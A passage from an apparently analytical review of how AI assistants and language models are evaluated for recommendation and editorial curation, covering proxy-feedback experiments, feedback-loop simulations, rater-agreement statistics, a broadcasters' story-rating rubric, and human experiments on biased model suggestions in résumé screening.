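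Proxy feedback can even be deliberately false. In another example, a reader likes a book about overcoming depression, and the assistant warns that this could reveal a health problem. If the reader agrees, the assistant sends the recommender extra likes for psychology textbooks, so that the reader looks like a psychologist, and then filters those textbooks out of the recommendations. The reader gains privacy, but the recommender now trains on likes that don't reflect the reader's preferences.

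### The test on Amazon records

Shu and colleagues used Amazon customers' records for films, books and video games. They gave each of 1,000 customers a simulated assistant running on GPT-4-0613 and split each customer's records into three equal parts, called the Learn Set, the Proxy Set and the Unseen Set. The assistant learned from the Learn Set and predicted which items in the Proxy Set the customer would like or dislike. The Unseen Set served as the final test. Another 221,861 customers, with about 4.6 million interactions, supplied ordinary training data for the recommenders.

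The first test measured how well the assistants' predictions matched the customers' real reactions in the Proxy Set. The Learn-Act-Critic loop and the Reflect agent each improved the match, and using both worked best. Assistants that learned from films, books and games together also did better than those that learned from only one of the three.

The main experiment asked whether proxy feedback improves a recommender. Shu and colleagues trained seven recommendation algorithms twice, once without the assistants' feedback on the Proxy Set and once with it. They scored the results with NDCG@10, a measure of how near the top of a ten-item list the right items appear. An item at position $i$ earns credit $rel_i$, which is 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, divided by a penalty that grows down the list:

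$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the best possible list}}$$

If a customer has one right item, a list scores 1 when that item is first, 0.5 when it is third, about 0.29 when it is tenth, and 0 when it is missing.

All seven algorithms improved for films, books, games and a mixture of the three. On the mixture, the score of LightGCN, which learns from the network of customers and items, rose from 0.3403 to 0.4058. If a customer has only one right item, that is roughly like moving the item from seventh place to between fourth and fifth.

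### What the proxy feedback gave away

This comparison doesn't isolate how well the assistants understood their customers, because the items in the Proxy Set came from the customers' own histories. When an assistant sends a like or dislike for an obscure crime novel, it also tells the recommender that the customer had chosen that novel out of thousands. The recommenders without assistants did not receive this information.

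Shu and colleagues recognised that the design might leak information, so they ran a control that replaced the assistant with a program that liked or disliked the same items at random. The table gives their NDCG@10 scores for the mixed products, and the last column shows the random program's gain divided by the assistant's.

| Algorithm | No proxy feedback | Random feedback | RAH assistant | Random gain as share of RAH gain |
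|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.3403 | 0.3790 | 0.4058 | 59% |
| PLMRec | 0.1075 | 0.1346 | 0.1378 | 89% |
| FM | 0.2421 | 0.2533 | 0.2549 | 88% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.1933 | 0.2302 | 0.2651 | 51% |
| ENMF | 0.2630 | 0.3056 | 0.3224 | 72% |
| NeuMF | 0.2891 | 0.3220 | 0.3451 | 59% |
| ItemKNN | 0.1657 | 0.2338 | 0.2567 | 75% |

A program with no information about anyone's taste achieved between half and nine tenths of the improvement. The assistants still beat it in all 28 comparisons of NDCG@10 (seven algorithms on films, books, games and the mixture), so their judgements probably added something. How much they added is less certain, because the tables give single values without a margin of error and some gaps are tiny, such as 0.2533 against 0.2549.

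A program that liked every item in the Proxy Set would be a better control than the random program, which disliked many items that the customers had enjoyed and so lost some of the information in the list. The new control would pass on the customers' choices without judging them, so if the assistants beat it too, their dislikes must be informative. Training the recommenders on the customers' true reactions to the same items would show how close the assistants came to the best possible result.

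In use, an assistant has to judge a recommender's suggestions, which may include things the recipient has never considered, and neither control would reproduce this. Researchers could remove the leak by drawing the Proxy Set from a recommender's suggestions instead of purchase histories. But most of these items have no recorded reaction, so someone would have to ask the recipients. Shu and colleagues named their reliance on offline evaluation as a limitation and planned online tests.

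### Feedback on unpopular items

People mostly rate what they have come across, so recommenders learn much more about popular items than about the rest. Shu and colleagues tried to correct this with proxy feedback. They had randomly chosen assistants judge items with fewer than ten reviews until each had at least ten. They then tested matrix factorisation on simulated "unbiased" data, sampled so that rarely reviewed items were more likely to be included.

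The usual remedy is inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to ratings that were unlikely to occur. If people had a 1% chance of seeing an item, each of its ratings counts a hundred times as much as a rating of an item that everyone saw. Inverse propensity scoring raised NDCG@10 from 0.1835 to 0.2148. Proxy feedback alone raised it to 0.5017, and the two together raised it to 0.5196.

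Here the assistants were chosen at random, so the leak from purchase histories should be small. Another reason the comparison is uneven is that inverse propensity scoring reweights the existing ratings, while RAH adds new ones to the kind of item that the test favours. The 1,000 customers' records contain about 62,000 interactions with almost 40,000 items. If the rule covered every item with fewer than ten reviews in those records, the assistants must have added at least 336,000 judgements, more than five for each real interaction.

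The reported comparison has no control that adds random likes and dislikes to the same unpopular items, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from the number of additions alone. The assistants' judgements are also hard to check. Every item in the Proxy Set has a real reaction, but hardly any of the randomly chosen customers would have reviewed the unpopular item that their assistant judged. A curator who used assistants this way to promote neglected songs or authors would be relying on invented opinions.

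### Later assistants on the recipient's side

Most later systems of this kind were also first tested on old records. In *InstructAgent*, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) proposed a "shield" that reorders a platform's list according to the recipient's written instructions. In each test, the model had to find one true item listed alongside nine random ones. For Amazon books, the best version put the right book first 35% of the time, compared with 31% for the strongest competitor and 10% for guessing. Across four datasets, it improved on the strongest competitor by 16.6% on average.

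GPT-4o-mini, rather than the recipients, wrote the instructions, basing each one on the customer's review of the item that the model then had to find. Because an instruction might give the answer away, Xu and colleagues used a model to filter out those from which it could confidently identify the item. As with RAH, information from the answer may still have leaked into the question, though here the researchers took steps beforehand to prevent it.

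A system that only reorders a list can't add new items to it. In *AgentRecommender*, Sato (2026) lets a model search further. It starts with the ten items that a service recommends, opens the pages of eight promising ones in turn, collects the recommendations shown there, and picks a new ten. In simulations with 100 people's records per dataset, one task was to include five films from before 1990 and five later ones. The service's own list never met this condition, even when reordered, while the list from Sato's agent met it 68% of the time. This shows the benefit of searching outside a shortlist, but the test only measured whether the lists met the condition, and no recipient said whether the films were good.

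In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 participants downloaded their own data and gave it to agents that ran on Claude models. One task was a replay, in which the agent had to pick out the participant's later Amazon purchases from among 40 decoys. Adding the participants' Google and YouTube history raised NDCG@5 from 0.648 to 0.684. In another task, the agent recommended 20 real videos, and the participants watched and judged them. This task is closer to actual use, because the videos did not come from a record of what the participant had already chosen.

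In a field study of several weeks, *Bonsai* (2025) let 15 users of the social network Bluesky describe the feed they wanted in plain language. The users felt more in control and found relevant posts, but building a feed took more effort, and some struggled with it. Tests on recorded ratings do not measure that effort. RAH aims to reduce the recipient's burden, but none of its tests measures how much time anyone spends.

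*Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to RAH and shares several authors with it. It presents MAP-V, a browser extension that hides unwanted posts. A person describes what bothers them, and MAP-V drafts a rule for them to edit and confirm. They can also appeal against a block, and MAP-V then proposes an exception. The parent in RAH's example had no such way to get *Batman* back.

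Filters like this often block too much. A filter meant to remove anxious marketing about technology may also remove a harmless article that explains a technology. Zhang and colleagues assembled 473 deliberately confusing posts, on which MAP-V's rate of wrongful blocking was 74.3% lower than a text-only filter's. They then gave MAP-V to 19 people to use on their real feeds for seven days, and the participants reported more control and less fear of missing something. This trial is better evidence about the daily use of a filter than a replay, but 19 people could easily miss rare errors in one week, and people can appeal only the blocks they notice.

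MAP-V also weakens people's overrides after they make them. People can move sliders to change how much a topic counts, but each adjustment shrinks to 65% of its size at every update so that a passing mood does not shape the profile permanently. After five updates, about 12% of the adjustment is left, so a person with a lasting preference would have to repeat it. Liu and Wang (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, argue that people should be able to inspect and revise the profiles that such systems keep. To do that in MAP-V, people would need to see settings such as the decay rate.

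### When recommendations become training data

RAH's tests cover one round of proxy feedback, whereas a working service retrains repeatedly on people's responses. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated five rounds with film ratings from MovieLens, Amazon book reviews and Yelp business reviews. In each round, the system recommended as many items to each active person as that person had actually consumed in the period. The simulation counted all the recommended items as consumed, added them to the data, and retrained the system.

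The experiments used language models in three roles. GPT-4o generated interactions between people and new items in one system and wrote profiles of people and items in another. In the third, a smaller open model, OPT-6.7B, produced the recommendations. The generated interactions are closest to RAH's proxy feedback, since the model reads a person's history and predicts which of two unrated items that person would prefer.

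In the first round, the systems with invented interactions and written profiles recommended more popular items than people had consumed, on all three datasets. The model that recommended directly matched people's real consumption or slightly favoured less popular items. The preference for popular items generally grew over the five rounds. Park and colleagues compared the lists with real consumption, so the first-round gap includes any preference for popular items that the underlying recommenders already had.

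This result seems to conflict with RAH's success on unpopular items. The model in EchoTrace also judged items with no ratings, yet the lists still favoured popular ones. RAH's assistants kept adding judgements until every selected item had ten, and the test gave unpopular items extra weight. Whether artificial feedback helps neglected items can therefore depend on the procedure.

Park and colleagues also found fabrications. Between 4% and 13% of the titles that the recommending model produced were not in the dataset. When GPT-4o guessed the occupations of MovieLens users, 93% of its guesses were wrong. It guessed that many users were film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the data. These errors did not decrease over the five rounds.

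Including real behaviour in the new data reduced the damage. On MovieLens, the recommending model's recall (the share of people's real choices that it found) fell by up to 6.2% between the first round and the fifth when recommendations supplied all the new data. Recall rose by 23.7% when half of the new data came from what people had really consumed. The model also relied less on its own earlier output. The item in a person's history that received most of the model's attention was one of its own past recommendations for 86–92% of people when recommendations supplied all the new data, and for 45–65% when half came from real consumption.

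Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the second setting supplied new information about people's tastes. Nobody reviewed the suggestions in either setting. In the first, simulated recipients accept every suggestion, which Park and colleagues describe as a stress test rather than a realistic condition. In the second, the real half of the data consists of choices that people made without this system. An editor who only approves or rejects a model's suggestions adds no such independent choices. If the result carries over to curators, it supports letting them pick some items from outside the shortlist and marking those picks in the data.

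On a public platform, it may be unclear whether a like came from a person or an agent. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a platform whose users are agents, and found that popularity and network structure shaped their behaviour more than stable individual tastes. If such agents become common on platforms for people, recommenders could misjudge what their human users like, and tests on recorded data would mix feedback from people and agents. The study infers this from Moltbook and did not measure it on a human platform. Even so, a service that accepts proxy feedback would be wise to label it.

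### Adding a curator to a replay

A replay can estimate how often an assistant is right ($m$ in the condition for useful review) because the recorded rating serves as the correct answer. It can also rule out a design before anyone tries it on people. For example, there would be little reason to try proxy feedback on people if it did no better than liking every item. A simulation in which everyone accepts everything can reveal errors that grow when nobody intervenes.

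A simulation on recorded ratings cannot measure $c$, the share of wrong suggestions that a person corrects, or $f$, the share of right suggestions that the person spoils. A programmer can assume values for them or have another language model play the reviewer, but the result then depends on the assumption. For example, in one of RAH's "not sure" cases, the assistant passes *Ironman* to the parent so that it can learn from the reaction. The benefit depends on whether a tired parent reacts at all, which the experiments could not measure because they included no parent.

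A newsletter editor's archive would allow a similar replay for curators. A model could learn from her first hundred issues and predict her choices in the next twenty. But she made those choices without seeing a model's suggestions, and her archive may not distinguish an article she rejected from one she never opened. Agreement with the archive would show that the model can imitate her past selections, but not whether she would still notice its mistakes with its ranked list in front of her. Testing that requires showing her suggestions that are sometimes wrong.

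## Comparing models' choices with curators' choices

Researchers can also compare a model's and a curator's choices from the same items. For example, the newsletter editor and a model each rate the same 200 articles without seeing the other's ratings. Unlike an archive of past issues, these ratings record the editor's opinion of every article, including the ones she would reject.

The editor has to work without seeing the model's scores, because they might influence hers. High agreement therefore shows that a model can imitate her, but not that seeing its scores would improve her decisions. The same is true of a replay of her archive.

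### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose the editor marks 20 of the 200 articles as suitable and the model marks 20 different ones. They disagree about those 40 articles and agree that the other 160 are unsuitable. Their raw agreement is 80%, even though the model found none of the articles the editor wants.

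Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement we would expect if both raters handed out the same number of marks at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The editor and the model each mark 10% of the articles as suitable, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. The observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is $(0.80 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance. If each had marked half of the articles as suitable, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

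In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item of a hospital checklist, but multi-rater kappa was only 0.027 because almost all the answers were the same.

The choice of statistic can also decide whether a model passes a test. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) used four language models to judge humanitarian situation reports. The study's plan required 0.7 agreement with human labels but did not name a statistic. All four models passed on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa. Another model's kappa fell from 0.762 on reports by professionals to 0.470 on machine-written ones, so good agreement on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

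On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Many researchers therefore also report how often two scores fall within one point of each other. But a random whole number from 1 to 5 is within one point of a human rating 40% of the time if the rating is 1 or 5, and 60% of the time otherwise, so the 47% that Hagar and colleagues measured in their live newsroom test is no clear improvement on guessing.

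### The Public Service Algorithm

European public broadcasters share stories through an exchange called A European Perspective. Papadopoulos (2026) reports 22 participating organisations and partners and more than 3,000 stories a day.

*Public Service Algorithm* tests whether language models can rate these stories by the editors' own values. A committee of mostly senior editors first developed four criteria in 2022: in-depth analysis, diversity, cross-border relevance and a forward-looking approach. The rubric lists five features for each criterion and awards one point per feature. For in-depth analysis, an article earns a point each for giving sources for its facts, including the essential details, having an expert voice, naming at least two sources and offering broader insights.

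Editors and models used this point system, but the models received longer definitions. For example, the editors' guide mentions analysis by a journalist who specialises in the subject, and the models' version adds that a byline naming only a news agency does not count. Each criterion had its own prompt, and the model had to write out its reasons before giving a number.

A points system makes a score easy to check, but it also contains editorial choices. For diversity, an article gets one point each for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, on a disadvantaged age group or disability, and on a gender or sexual minority. The other two points are for personal testimony and for explaining a group's vulnerability. A thorough report on discrimination against Sami speakers can therefore score at most three out of five unless it also covers another kind of group, though an editor might well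 think it the best diversity story of the day.

The researchers chose 30 articles at random and used English translations. They recruited 30 experienced editors, and 27 took part. Eight models rated the same articles: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral NeMo, Command R+, Qwen 2.5 72B and WizardLM-2.

| Criterion | Reliability of the editors' average | How the models' ratings compared |
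|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.942 | Close, though sometimes too high for short or simple articles |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.891 | Generally close, but some models were more generous and others stricter |
| Diversity | 0.791 | Often lower than the editors' |
| Forward looking | 0.747 | Varied, with some models consistently lower |

The reliability figures are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between articles. They look high partly because they describe the average of many editors. If one editor's rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ editors has

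$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

In *Better Together*, a test of a rubric for intelligence reports, reliability rose from 0.498 with two raters to 0.897 with 15. The researchers who tested the Public Service Algorithm dropped editors with too many missing ratings from their reliability calculation and did not report how many remained. If 15 remained, a single editor's reliability would be about 0.52 for in-depth analysis and only 0.16 for forward looking. Two editors on successive shifts could therefore choose quite different "forward-looking" stories even though the panel's average is fairly stable.

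Missing ratings also affect the averages. The completion rate was 68.9%, with one editor rating only three articles and another giving a single rating. (The paper mentions over 4,000 ratings, but 30 editors, 30 articles and four criteria allow at most 3,600.) Some editors were far stricter than others, with one averaging 0.18 for diversity and another 3.2. An article could therefore rank higher simply because a generous editor had rated it and a strict one had not. Subtracting each editor's own average before combining the scores would reduce this problem, though it would not help with an editor who gave only one rating.

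The reported agreement figures for individual models cover only the overall top five of the 30 articles. NDCG@5 is higher when the articles that editors rated highly are near the top of the ranking.

| Model | Articles shared with the editors' top five | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0.950 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.907 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.817 |
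| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.812 |
| WizardLM-2 | 2 | 0.655 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.512 |

The paper gives the best two models' overlap with the curators as 75%, but four out of five articles is 80%. Two lists of five drawn at random from 30 articles share at least two about 18% of the time, so the weakest results could be due to chance. Such lists share four or more less than once in a thousand draws. But one different article would change a model's overlap by 20 percentage points, so this overlap is a poor basis for choosing between Qwen and GPT-4o.

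The models tended to disagree with the editors about the same articles. Six of the eight models put article 28 in their top five, although the editors did not, and seven left out article 01, which the editors included. Adding more models does not help much when they make the same choices. A vote among the eight would produce a top five with only three of the editors' choices, fewer than Qwen or Mistral NeMo found alone.

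### From scores to a ranking

To rank articles, an operator has to combine the four scores. A simple way is a weighted sum, where $r_j(a)$ is article $a$'s score on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion:

$$S(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_j\, r_j(a)$$

Suppose an investigation into water policy scores 5 for in-depth analysis, 3 for cross-border relevance and 0 for the other two criteria. A profile of a clinic run by Roma nurses scores 2, 2, 3 and 2 on the same four. With equal weights, the profile wins by 9 points to 8. If in-depth analysis counts double, the investigation wins by 13 to 11. Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can affect the ranking more than a one-point difference in the model's scores.

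Even when the criteria have equal weights, those with more varied scores have more influence on the ranking. In the editors' ratings, 55% of the diversity scores were 0, so two articles often tied on this criterion. Scores for in-depth analysis varied more and would decide more of the order.

An operator can also show editors only the articles that score above a cut-off, which has to suit the model. Command R+ gave articles an average score of 0.14 for "forward looking", so a minimum score of 2 would remove almost everything it rated.

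*The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* is YEP News' own account of the system it operates. The model scores every article in the exchange from 0 to 5, and editors can see the ranking, check the reasons and adjust the scores. YEP News is also testing the system to preselect stories for its website. The account gives no figures on how often editors change a score or whether their changes improve the selection.

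YEP News also uses a separate classifier, which is not a generative language model, to find constructive journalism, and reports "around 88% accuracy". How good that is depends on the mix of test stories. If 88% of them were not constructive, a program that rejected every story would be just as accurate.

### How much judgement fits in a rubric?

The eight models in the Public Service Algorithm test date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. The closest comparison is the newsroom study by Hagar and colleagues, which tested five models, the newest being GPT-5. GPT-5 gave exactly the annotators' average score less often than the older o4-mini did (37% of the time versus 46%). All five models scored leads higher on average than people did.

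In the live test, the reporter gave a high rating to half of the leads that o3 rated 4 or 5, and o3 picked out half of the leads that she rated highly. Three of the leads that both rated highly were new to her. Those three may be worth more to a reporter than close agreement about the rest, but an agreement statistic counts them the same as any other match.

Models can agree with people more often when they consider criteria separately before choosing. In *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025), models chose the better of two news articles, and researchers compared 283 of these choices with human ones. When GPT-4 gave only an overall verdict, it agreed with people 53% of the time, barely more than the half or so expected from guessing. Its agreement rose to 72% when it first compared the articles on six dimensions, such as importance and readability. For Gemini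 2.5 Flash, agreement rose from 59% to 69%.

Real front pages are harder to predict. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), researchers used archived newspaper homepages to predict which of two articles the editors had placed more prominently. The predictions scored about 0.65 over 71,693 pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human annotators could explain 69% to 90% of the placements with familiar news values such as timeliness and conflict. The researchers take this as a sign that better criteria could capture more of the editors' judgement. But explaining a choice afterwards is easier than predicting it, since most prominent stories are timely or involve a conflict.

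*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can pass a concept to one another in words. One model labelled texts according to a written instruction. A second model saw only the texts and labels, and had to reconstruct the instruction. The researchers then checked whether the reconstructed instruction produced the same labels on new texts.

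Spangher and colleagues repeated this for about 1,200 concepts and projected the results to more capable models. Concepts that depend on a local pattern, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, passed well between models. Those tied to identity and social groups seemed likely to remain difficult, even with examples. People agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the concepts that were hard for models. The difficulty with identity and social groups may help explain why the models in the broadcasters' test did worse on diversity than on in-depth analysis, though Spangher and colleagues did not test the broadcasters' rubric. Editors can work on the wording themselves, as encyclopedia editors did in *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and Erslev, 2026), but some of their judgement may be hard to write down.

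### Experts as judges of finished recommendations

Another method is to have experts rate a system's recommendations. In *HELM*, Mehta (2026) had 12 experts rate recommendations of films, books and restaurants in 847 scripted scenarios, such as a request for a film to watch on a date. The experts assessed what a recipient would receive and did not choose any items themselves, so the study has no curator.

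Mehta compared five recommenders on five dimensions: how well the system understood the request, the quality of its explanations, how natural the conversation was, whether it supported justified trust, and fairness and diversity. Three of the recommenders were language-based: GPT-4, a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted for recommendation, and P5, an older text-to-text model. The other two were a conventional recommender, which learns from past ratings, and a random one.

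GPT-4 scored highest on the first four dimensions, including 4.21 out of 5 for explanations, but lowest of the five systems on fairness and diversity, with 3.12. An automatic measure, the Gini coefficient, was used to measure how unevenly each system spread its recommendations over the available items. It is 0 if every item appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few items take almost every place. GPT-4 had a Gini coefficient of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the conventional recommender. Only 12.4% of the items appeared in GPT-4's top-100 lists, compared with 31.5% for the conventional recommender.

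Mehta suggests that GPT-4 recommends items that people often discuss online because its training text contains so much about them. A bookshop curator who used it for a shortlist might keep getting books she already knows. But an even spread of recommendations does not prove that they are good, since the random recommender had the most even spread by far, with a Gini coefficient of 0.12.

The results on explanations are more worrying for a curator. Experts rated GPT-4's explanations 4.02 out of 5 for faithfulness, but an automatic check against the item records found them only 81.7% accurate. Explanations from fixed templates were 97.1% accurate and got a lower rating, 3.78. Mehta reports that 18.3% of GPT-4's explanations contained errors, but the paper's formula counts claims rather than explanations. It may also count claims as failures when the checker could not verify them, so the true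 error rate could be lower.

Mehta reports good agreement among the experts, between 0.78 and 0.87 depending on the dimension, but not how many scenarios had more than one rater. Agreement can be measured only on those scenarios. Twelve experts each rated 70 to 80 scenarios, which gives at most 960 assessments, or barely one per scenario.

### What models select from social media

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that models selected with the pool they chose from. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each received 100 posts at a time from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit and had to pick ten. The models saw up to 200 characters of each post, without the author's name or the number of likes.

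One of the six prompts simply asked the model to rank the posts, and the other five asked for posts that would be interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative or likely to start a debate. Three models, three platforms and six prompts make 54 combinations, and each ran 100 times. The models picked 54,000 of the 540,000 posts they were shown, though the paper describes all 540,000 as selections.

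The models usually selected posts that were more polarised than the pool, according to a classifier that scored posts from 0 to 1. The size of this bias depended on the prompt's wording. The average score of selected posts was higher than the pool's by 0.231 with the debate prompt, 0.208 with the neutral prompt and 0.149 with the prompt that asked for informative posts. The difference almost disappeared with the "general audience" and "popular" prompts. For a few combinations of model and platform, the selected posts were less polarised than the pool.

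Toxicity depended much more on the instructions. The average toxicity score of Claude's selections was 0.138 above the pool's average when the prompt asked for engaging posts and 0.103 below it when the prompt asked for informative posts. Gemini's results were similar, and GPT-4o mini's changed less.

On Twitter/X, the share of posts by left-leaning authors rose from 17.9% in the pool to about 27% in the selections, on average. The increase was 16.7 percentage points with the debate prompt and 14.4 with the neutral one, but there was no increase with the "popular" prompt. Right-leaning authors still accounted for about 39% of the selected posts on average, down from 43.4% in the pool, so these averages do not support Pagan and colleagues' claim that the selections invert the pool's political composition.

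The political result is also less certain than the number of posts suggests. Two other language models inferred the authors' leanings, and more than a third of the posts came from authors they could not classify. The Twitter/X data covered only 279 authors, so a few people who often post about the news could have a large effect. The models also tended to choose posts about news and social issues over posts about daily life, which may explain part of both the polarisation and the political lean. The models were given the posts without names, so removing names would not reduce either effect.

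The study measures how far the models' selections differ from a random draw, and no human curators did the same task. An editor's selections would differ from a random draw too, and she would probably also choose a post about an election over one about breakfast. To find out whether models select more polarised posts than editors do, researchers would have to give both the same 100 posts.

### What a curator could notice from the picks

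A curator who sees only the ten selected posts could notice an insult, a repeated story or a list with nothing but politics, but she would have trouble noticing the average political shift. If 17.9% of the pool comes from left-leaning authors, a random list of ten contains 1.8 of their posts on average. The models' lists contained about 2.7, and a difference of less than one post is well within the normal variation between lists.

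Over 30 lists, the difference grows to about 81 posts instead of 54, which a curator could notice by counting. But the curator would also need to know what was in the pool, since 81 out of 300 may otherwise look like a cautious selection from a left-leaning platform. Because of the shortlist ceiling, even a curator who reads carefully cannot recover the posts that the model left out.

The operator could show the curator the make-up of the pool and of the model's selections side by side, for example by topic and source. It could also add to each list a few randomly chosen posts that the model rejected, without marking them. If the curator picks those about as often as the model's suggestions, the model's ranking is adding little to her choice.

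## Controlled experiments on people who decide with a model's suggestions

To measure how a suggestion affects a curator's choice, researchers must show it to some people and withhold it from others. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a clear difference between their choices most likely comes from the suggestion. The experiments closest to a curator's work use suggestions that are simulated or come from an older kind of model, and most use participants who do not select items professionally.

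### Biased suggestions in résumé screening

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gave a recruiter's task to 528 people in the United States, found through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Eight of the 16 occupations, such as housekeeper, paid $30,000 to $35,000 a year, and the other eight, such as nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000.

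Four of the five candidates were about equally good. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and for each job the researchers used the four that 40 other people had rated most similarly. All the candidates had men's names. The names and club memberships suggested that two of the four were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers excluded from the analysis any round in which a participant chose him.

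Everyone did the first round without suggestions. The other three rounds came in random order, one with neutral suggestions, one with moderately biased ones and one with severely biased ones. The suggestions were simulated, not produced by a live model. To set the moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues had three language models rank résumés by how closely they matched a job description. These models turn texts into numbers for comparison and are not chatbots. The moderately biased suggestions favoured White candidates as often as those models had, between 61% and 83.5% of the time depending on the comparison. The severely biased suggestions named both candidates of one group and neither of the other. Some participants saw each bias in the opposite direction.

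A participant who chose three of the four good candidates always took two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated share of rounds in which two of the three chosen were White.

| Suggestions | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the others | 25% | 23% |
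| Severely favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour the others | 9% | 14% |

The 90% is the share of rounds in which White candidates got two of the three interview places, not the share of interviews that went to them. For a well-paid job, a White candidate's chance of an interview rose from about 75% without suggestions to 95% when the suggestions severely favoured White candidates. For an equally good candidate from the other group, it fell from about 75% to 55%.

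The round without suggestions always came first, but practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain any of the difference between it and the later rounds. Participants' choices were still close to even in the neutral rounds, which were mixed in with the biased ones.

Under moderate bias, the participants' rates did not differ significantly from the simulated model's, and Wilson and colleagues conclude that people copied its bias almost exactly. But the participants had little reason to reject its suggestions, since the candidates were about equally good. The bias was also hard to see, because each participant saw only one severely biased list, and a fair model choosing two of the four good candidates at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time.

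The experiment therefore measures how much suggestions influence a choice between equally qualified candidates. It does not test whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate. Choices between equally qualified candidates are common in recruitment, though, because several people with similar records often compete for the last interview place.

### What weakened the effect

Half of the experiment examined the effect of taking an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures that pair racial groups with high or low status. Some employers use these tests in bias training. Participants who took the test before screening résumés were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

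This is weak evidence for a remedy. None of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The significant result was that the effect of the test's timing on people's choices depended on the status of the job, regardless of the model's suggestions. The test may therefore have changed people's choices in general without making them more resistant to a biased model. Their scores on the test did not predict their choices.

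Even participants who called the suggestions poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the suggestions severely favoured the other group. Those who said the suggestions had not been important to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped bias was more obvious. These comparisons were exploratory, but they are a reason not to rely on curators' own reports of how much the model influences them.

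### Recruiters with better and worse models

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing platform to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured adults' math skills, so each decision had a right answer. The recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

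Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without a model or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The two imperfect models were conventional prediction programs that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, and neither was a language model. The recruiters knew how accurate their model was. They judged four applications unaided and eight with the model, learning after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the next 32 applications, which they judged without feedback.

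Recruiters followed better models more often. On average, they were more accurate with any of the three models than alone. But recruiters with the 75% model spent longer on each application than those with the 85% model, and did better on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better model can make people less attentive and so lead to worse joint decisions.

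The confidence scale runs from 1, for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence, to 10, for a right one made with extreme confidence. A right decision made with no confidence scores 6, and a wrong one scores 5. A recruiter who is right 75% of the time averages 7.75 if she always has extreme confidence and 5.75 if she never has any. The weaker model's advantage was not significant on the simpler measure of right and wrong decisions.

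Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimated from Dell'Acqua's regressions that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the 75% model and 74.4% with the 85% model. With about 40 recruiters in each of the two groups that used a model, the one-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 1.7 points even if every decision were independent. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take some 29,000 decisions per group, or more than 900 recruiters judging 32 applications each.

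Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One group read that the model had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these words could have affected how hard the recruiters worked. He expects the difference in time and effort to replicate better than the difference in accuracy.

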